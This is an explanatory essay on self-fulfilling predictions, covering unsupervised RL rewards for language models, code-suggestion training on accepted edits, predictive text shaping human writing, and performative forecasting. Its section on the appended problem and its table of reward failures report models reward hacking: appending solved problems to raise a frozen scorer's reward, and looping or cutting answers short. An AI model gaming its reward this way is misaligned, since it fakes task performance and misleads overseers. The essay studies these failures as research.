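Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the vocabulary size, and p is the probability of each possible token at each position. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the score is 0 when both are equally likely, 0.51 when the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, and 1.61 when they are 99 and 1 per cent.

The training program samples seven answers to each problem and reinforces the ones with above-average self-certainty. Nobody tells it which answers are correct. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights on 7,500 mathematics problems. The larger model scored as follows:

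| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreement with its own most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

A model's confidence works as a reward because confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Some of the gain also came from better-formed output. At first, the smaller model wrote repetitive nonsense when prompted in chat format, and training on self-certainty largely stopped this. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, report gains from a similar reward for low entropy in the model's own probabilities.

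#### The appended problem

In the runs above, the model being trained also computed the self-certainty scores. Zhao and colleagues then tried scoring with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

This is probably the published result closest to the steering that Byrnes described. The solved problem was easy for the scorer to predict, so adding it raised the average over the whole answer. Training could reinforce this even if the model had no representation of the effect. Presumably, some sampled answers ended with an easily predicted addition by chance, scored well, and became more common.

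The trick did not appear when the model scored itself, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a score that changes along with the model prevents such exploitation. Other groups did see performance decline with such scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which models trained on entropy or self-certainty at first rivalled models trained on correct answers, then became worse than they were before training.

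#### Short answers and loops

He and colleagues compared five rewards of this kind by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each one on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The rewards led to different kinds of failure.

| Reward | What the model earns it for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Giving its own most common answer | Slow decline |
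| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty at each token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability for the tokens it wrote | Repetition |

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 35 per cent and a hundred have less than 0.003 per cent. A model rewarded for this probability can therefore increase its reward by stopping early.

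Averaging the log probability over tokens removes this penalty but rewards padding. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for 400 tokens at −0.01 each, the average rises to about −0.11, although the solution is no better.

Unlike the loops of models trained only on fixed text, this repetition arose because training rewarded it. A language model can therefore learn to produce predictable text at the expense of the task when training directly rewards predictability, which supports the third position in this debate. The experiments do not show whether the network represented predictability as a goal.

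### The majority answer that confirms itself

*TTRL* (2025), an early method of this kind, trains a model on questions without their answers. It samples many answers to each question from the model, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every sample that matches it. The most common answer is in effect a prediction of the right answer, and the reward makes the model give that answer more often.

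Ding calculates how this works for a question with two possible answers and a vote among three samples. Let p be the model's probability of giving the first answer. A sample with the first answer earns the reward unless both of the others disagree, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)². For a sample with the second answer, the chance is 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1, and putting it into the policy gradient from the two-token example gives an average update of

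p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The update is 0.048 at p = 0.6, so the first answer becomes more common, and −0.048 at p = 0.4, so it becomes rarer. The update is zero only at 0, ½ and 1. The point at ½ is unstable, like the middle forecast for the newspaper's bank. Even a slight lead for one answer tends to grow until the model always gives that answer.

The formula does not take into account which answer is true. Training improves the model if the correct answer starts at 60 per cent, but eliminates the correct answer if it starts at 40 per cent. In the bank example, a forecast of failure could become accurate by causing a run, whereas the vote here cannot make a wrong answer correct, because it changes only what the model will say next time.

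He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the leading answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model converges on giving the initial majority answer every time. Their experiments were mostly consistent with this. They trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward, and in 22 cases training only made the model's leading answer more likely. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

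A model trained on the full collection with majority voting at first matched or beat one trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated, across different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, numbers of samples and penalties for diverging from the original model. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 updates.

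*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that false majorities cause the collapse. It compares training on correct answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones masked out. Masking stabilised performance, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Without masking, each round of training reinforced the errors of the last, and the majority answers became less accurate for some time before the model's scores dropped sharply.

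Another remedy is to use evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, which can correct a popular but false answer before the reward entrenches it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks two warning signs, the leading answer's share and how often the lead changes. Both can be measured without an answer key, but a large, stable majority can also be wrong.

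#### One answer to every problem

In extreme cases, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. He et al. found that training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. This is odd if training simply moves the model towards its own majority answer on each problem.

Ding attributes this to problems sharing weights. In a simplified model, each problem has one parameter of its own, and all problems share another, which might represent a general preference for a certain number. Each problem's own parameter gets only that problem's share of the training, so it takes longer to settle when there are more problems. The shared parameter is trained on every problem, so it grows at the same rate however many there are. With more problems, the shared preference therefore has more time to become dominant before the individual parameters settle.

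When a problem's leading answer has a probability below about 79 per cent, a small push towards one answer produces updates that increase the push. Above that threshold, the push fades. If the problems depend half as strongly on the shared parameter, roughly four times as many are needed to cause a collapse.

In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism at that scale. But Ding's method for forecasting which runs would fail was right no more often than a rule that always predicts failure. The work is a recent preprint by a single author.

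A model that answers every question with the same number is about as predictable to itself as possible. According to Ding, the model ends up this way because training on all the questions happens to change the same weights, not because the model compares futures that are easy to predict with ones that are hard.

### Forecasters trained on questions already resolved

Reinforcement learning on sampled text does not always let a model influence the outcome it is scored against. In methods that He and colleagues describe, a model writes reasoning before it predicts the next token of an existing document. Training rewards the reasoning based on the prediction it led to, but the token is already in the document, so the model can earn more only by predicting it better.

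Researchers train forecasters in much the same way. They collect questions about past events, give the model information from before each event, and reward it according to what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, with news articles published before the forecast date. Its best system, which combined seven training runs, reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

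*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) extends this training to questions without a fixed list of answers. *AlphaBet* (2026) built a similar set of 52,183 questions from news articles to compare its method with the earlier one. The model received only evidence dated more than 30 days before the recorded answer.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search for its own evidence. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and removed search results published after each question's cutoff. The model's earlier choices now affect what it reads next, and training rewards each search based on the forecast that followed. After training, the model searched 2.25 times per question instead of 3.8, and its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of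 the Brier score, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256.

A model in this position can choose its evidence but can't affect the outcome. If it searched only for pages that made it confident, it would lose points whenever its confidence was misplaced. A reward for self-certainty doesn't penalize misplaced confidence, so the source of the reward matters more here than the fact that the model writes its own text.

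The protection would disappear if developers published the forecasts and trained on what happened next. In the earlier example, the bank's risk of failure is 30 per cent plus half the announced figure, so repeated retraining would move the forecast to the fixed point at 60 per cent.

Reinforcement learning with the Brier score, where lower is better, would instead favour a forecast of certain failure. If the model outputs a failure probability of p, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest when p is 1. After that forecast, 80 per cent of such banks fail and the average score is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 60 per cent.

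A model would probably need results from hundreds of similar banks to learn this. Raising the forecast by ten points improves the expected score by only 0.01, while the score for a single bank at a forecast of 60 per cent is either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on whether the bank fails. Most questions on a prediction market also concern events that one model's forecast can hardly affect.

### Suggestions that users accept or reject

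In some products, the prediction does affect the outcome within seconds. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

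In their simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making suggestions only when p is above 25 per cent. The company releases an updated model, collects users' reactions and starts the next round of training within about two hours. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day.

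A programmer can make a suggested line of code a correct prediction by accepting it. Suppose she would have typed one line unaided half the time, and accepts the suggestion only in those cases. Its average reward is 0.25. She would have typed another line only 30 per cent of the time, but accepts it 60 per cent of the time because it looks reasonable, so its average reward is 0.35. Training favours the second line, although the first is a better prediction of what she would have done alone. The second may also be better code, but the reward is the same whether she accepted it for that reason or because accepting was easier than thinking of something else.

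Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement could therefore have come from withholding suggestions that users were likely to reject. The figures give little sign that the model had learned to get programmers to accept lines they would not have written, but they do not measure this separately.

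A suggestion might also make later suggestions more likely to be accepted, if it steers a project towards code that the model can easily complete. The training formula that Jackson and colleagues give does not reward this, because it treats the code on a user's screen as drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the model. A suggestion therefore gets credit only for its own acceptance. In reality, accepted suggestions become part of the code from which the model makes its next predictions. The company's full reward also accounts for further suggestions elsewhere in the code, which may extend the credit over several steps.

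The choice of which model to release can extend it further. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source version of this kind of training, recommends comparing the old and new models on live users and keeping the new one if its acceptance rate is higher. If each user stays with one model for several weeks, the comparison also includes the effect of early suggestions on later ones. A model could then have the higher acceptance rate because it made its users' code more uniform.

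## How predicted text changes what people write and what models train on next

Phone keyboards make suggestions like Cursor's, showing likely next words above the keys. Tapping a suggestion makes the keyboard's prediction come true. Text written this way can end up on the web and later in a model's training data, so a prediction might affect both what somebody writes and what the next model learns. This would create a feedback loop, though not necessarily one that selects for any particular kind of prediction.

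### Suggested words

For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each caption 12 photographs on a touchscreen. The keyboard always showed its three most likely next words for four captions, showed none for another four, and showed them only when its language model was confident for the remaining four. The researchers called a word predictable if the keyboard would have offered it before the writer typed the first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

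| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 7.9 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Shown when confident | 7.5 | 5.8 | 57% |
| Always shown | 8.3 | 5.6 | 61% |

When suggestions were always visible, writers used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption. The increase in predictable words was too small to distinguish from chance. The same model would have scored six points higher on accuracy when tested on captions written with its help than on captions written without it. The suggestions influenced what people wrote, but training did not select for that influence, because the researchers had trained the model beforehand on existing captions and did not update it.

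Arnold and colleagues suspect two causes. A writer who would have typed "hitter" may settle for "man" because the keyboard offers it, and one about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested and skip "green". In 69 per cent of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered the word after next at least once. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because people wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter.

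The researchers warned that commercial keyboards may not have effects of the same size. Their model had no access to the photographs, and when 48 participants ignored the suggestions in a practice round, the program encouraged them to try again.

The effect on length also depends on the tool. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021), people who wrote with a model's help produced longer captions, with more distinct three-word sequences, than people who wrote alone. The assisted captions were still easier for GPT-2 to predict on average.

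### Help with whole essays

A chatbot can write whole passages, so it has more room to change what somebody says. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Heavy users' essays were neutral nearly 70 per cent more often. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and 28 of the 55 had it write less than 40 per cent of their text. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

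A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT, with an expert's comments and each student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the revisions using embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions, while all the models moved them further and in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. A model asked to fix the grammar deleted "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently".

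Two other experiments, summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), also found that people's texts become more alike when a model helps them write. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less when people wrote them with a tuned model, and Doshi and Hauser found that model-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a tuned model repeats many of the same phrases when it answers the same prompt again, so people who ask it for similar help will tend to get similar text.

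Suggestions can also influence people who reject them. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing while a model suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of it. Their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift was larger than among people who only read a list of the same arguments, and it also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions.

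In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on topics such as the death penalty weeks in advance. Their opinions again moved towards the model's side, and warning them about the bias did not reduce the shift. Nobody knows yet whether such shifts last.

A developer who trained on accepted suggestions would miss much of this influence, because a rejected suggestion counts as a failure even if it changed the writer's mind. The researchers instructed the models to be biased, so the experiments are evidence that suggestions influence writers, but not that training selects for that influence.

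### Words that spread from chatbots

Since 2022, words that chatbots favour have also become more common in text generally. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020 and 2021 with news writing from 2023 and 2024. Use of these words rose in 26 languages and fell in 8. On average it rose by 15.1 per cent, while use of matched ordinary words fell by 4.5 per cent. But the rise may come from journalists pasting in chatbot text rather than adopting its vocabulary.

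Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked at unscripted speech. They first identified the words that ChatGPT uses more than people do by comparing scientific abstracts written by people with versions that ChatGPT had edited. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then collected 1.4 million podcast episodes and used a classifier that was about 90 per cent accurate to keep only spontaneous conversation.

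The estimate of how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT combines the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From 13 to 18 months after the release, podcast episodes on science and technology contained "delve" about 44 per cent more often than this estimate (95 per cent confidence interval, 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was about 30 per cent on both education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed a slight decrease.

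Several checks make other causes less likely. The result barely changed when the researchers left out the channels that used the word most. When they moved the supposed starting date to each of 28 earlier months, they found no comparable rise in the words ChatGPT favours. Among the 3,535 words they tested, the increase was concentrated in the 36 that ChatGPT favours most, 28 of which became more common.

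*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate increase in the use of these words in unscripted speech, but notes that many were already becoming more common before 2022, so chatbots may have amplified an existing trend. Comparing each word with others that had previously followed the same trend addresses much of this concern, but some words might have started spreading faster even without chatbots.

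Yakura and colleagues also tested the influence directly. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to say, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and still used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The researchers had assigned the words at random, so the participants' existing habits can't explain the difference.

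Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By the end of the recordings, it was 15 per cent below the estimate on science and technology podcasts and 30 per cent below it on business podcasts. The decline began at about the time OpenAI gave free users a newer model, and by then many people had also learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of machine-written text. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. If speakers drop a word because chatbots use it, the chatbots' use of the word makes their wording a worse prediction of how people talk.

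### Training on text that models wrote

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* points out that the language people produce today becomes training data, then a model's output, and eventually part of what people read and hear. Model-written text can also reach the next model without people first adopting its wording, when developers collect web pages that contain it or generate documents for training.

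Training a model on another model's output can remove rare words. Suppose each model in a series learns the word frequencies in its training text exactly, and each successor trains only on text sampled from the model before it. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 tokens. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. On average, the chance that two randomly drawn tokens are different words is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation, where N is the number of tokens in the sample. Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse.

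Each word's frequency stays the same on average, and chance determines which words disappear. With billions of tokens in the sample, the frequency of common words would hardly change, and the words and facts lost would be rare ones. Real networks also give some probability to words they have not seen, which slows the loss of words further.

Variety disappears much faster if developers generate the training text at a low temperature. Suppose people choose "explore" 60 per cent of the time and "delve" 40 per cent, and the temperature setting squares these probabilities and rescales them. The model then writes "explore" 69 per cent of the time. If the next model learns these new probabilities and generates text at the same temperature, the share rises to 84 per cent, and a third generation reaches 96 per cent.

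Keeping human text in the training data limits this. If people keep choosing "explore" 60 per cent of the time, successive models learn the following probabilities for it.

| Human share of training text | After three generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| Half | 71% | 75% |
| Nine-tenths | 61% | 61% |

In the last two rows, the models settle at a fixed point, where human text lowers the figure as much as low-temperature text raises it. With ordinary sampling, any steady share of human text would keep the average at 60 per cent.

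The table assumes that human writers keep their habits. If they adopt the models' words, as the speakers in the picture game did, the human-written part of the training text shifts too and does less to limit the models' drift. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues on a related risk, cultural "lock-in", in which generative models reinforce their earlier preferences.

None of this is steering towards easy text. "Explore" wins because it was already the likelier word, whatever comes after it.

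### What selection between generations would take

The text is fixed during each training run, even if an earlier model wrote all of it, so any selection can only happen between runs, when people or programs decide which text to keep. Their choices would select for steering only if they kept an opening more often because predictable text follows it, and the next model learned to write such openings.

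An extension of the solar-cell example shows this. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, of which 600 recommend pyrite in hundreds of different ways and 400 recommend hematite in just two versions. A developer keeps the 500 reports to which the model gives the highest probability. These include all 400 hematite reports and only 100 pyrite reports, so a new model trained on them recommends hematite 80 per cent of the time. The answer Byrnes feared has become the usual one, although each model only learned the frequencies in the text it was given.

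Removing duplicates instead would have the opposite effect, leaving two hematite reports against about 450 on pyrite. So whether the loop favours predictable sequels depends on how developers choose their data, and a developer could create or remove this selection without thinking about steering.

There is evidence for some of the necessary steps. People adopt a model's words, and their writing becomes more predictable when they do. Models also pick up tendencies from text that other models wrote, as Tice and colleagues found with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI.

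The evidence is weakest for the intermediate step, in which text gets kept or copied because it makes later text easier to predict. Knowing that a writer accepted a suggested word tells us little about what will follow it. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning*, accepted suggestions had more adjectives, adverbs and nouns, while rejected ones had more determiners, such as "the" and "a", so people do not seem to have preferred the most predictable words.

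A later model can also fail to inherit an earlier model's habit. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than the models that made the word famous, even though people had copied it widely. The preference may have weakened because OpenAI changed its data or training methods. Developers make many such changes between generations, and any of them could interrupt a slow process of selection.

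Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows a steering habit through several generations of models. Researchers could run one with the documents proposed earlier, in which answer A leads to fixed text and answer B to random symbols. They would train two series of models, with each model trained on the previous one's output. In the first series they would keep a random sample of the documents, and in the second only the most probable ones. If A became consistently more common in only the second series, that would show that the filter selects for it.

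### Forecasts that people act on

Hospitals, banks and employment offices already use predictive models whose forecasts change what happens to people. Most of these are not language models, but they show how the feedback loop works when those outcomes become training data.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on such forecasts and uses hospital models to illustrate how a forecast can cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. A model that predicts a patient's death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers leaving a concert down the fastest road that it is no longer the fastest. These examples explain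 how the effect works but do not measure its size.

Invented numbers can illustrate what retraining would do in the hospital cases. Suppose 60 per cent of a certain kind of patient die with treatment and 95 per cent die without it, and doctors withdraw treatment when the forecast is 80 per cent or more. A forecast of 60 per cent will look accurate. But if the first model predicts 85 per cent, doctors withdraw treatment and 95 per cent of these patients die. The retrained model then predicts 95 per cent, and that forecast looks accurate from then on. The hospital's records no longer contain any treated patients of this kind whose outcomes could show the mistake.

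Suppose that patients return to hospital 30 per cent of the time without follow-up care and 10 per cent with it, and that staff arrange this care when a model forecasts a return rate of 20 per cent or more. A forecast of 30 per cent leads staff to arrange care, which lowers the rate to 10 per cent. The retrained model then forecasts 10 per cent, so staff stop arranging care and the rate goes back up to 30 per cent. Ordinary retraining therefore repeatedly leads staff to withdraw care because the care lowered the rate.

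Fybish and Susnjak note that a bank that refuses loans based on a model's predictions will later have data only on the loans it approved. If the model was wrong about the applicants the bank rejected, the next model will have no repayment records from them to correct the error.

To measure how much a forecast changes an outcome, researchers have to separate its influence from the accuracy it would have had anyway. King and Mertens describe an experiment that did this by making the forecasts random. In 1968, Rosenthal and Jacobson reported giving all the children at an elementary school an intelligence test that they passed off to teachers as a test of future "blooming". They picked about a fifth of the children at random and told the teachers to expect remarkable progress from them. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others.

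The prediction carried no information about the children, so it could come true more often than chance only by changing how the teachers treated them. King and Mertens also cite a later review in which Jussim and Harber caution against overstating the size of such effects.

A forecast can defeat itself by prompting people to prevent what it predicts. For example, employment offices predict which job seekers will be out of work for a long time and offer them training, which should help them find a job sooner if it is effective. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how far a model's error on a sample can differ from its error on the whole population once people react to the forecasts. They illustrate these limits with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. These limits loosen as more people receive training, so the more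 an office changes the outcomes, the less reliably it can learn about the population from them.

Their worst case is a model that looks accurate in a trial because the participants fulfil its forecasts, then fails after release because everyone else does the opposite. A small trial of a chatbot's forecasts could mislead its developers in the same way. The developers could measure the chatbot's influence more directly by following Rosenthal and Jacobson, showing each user one of two defensible forecasts at random and comparing the outcomes. As long as they kept the results out of training, the experiment would not itself select for forecasts that come true.
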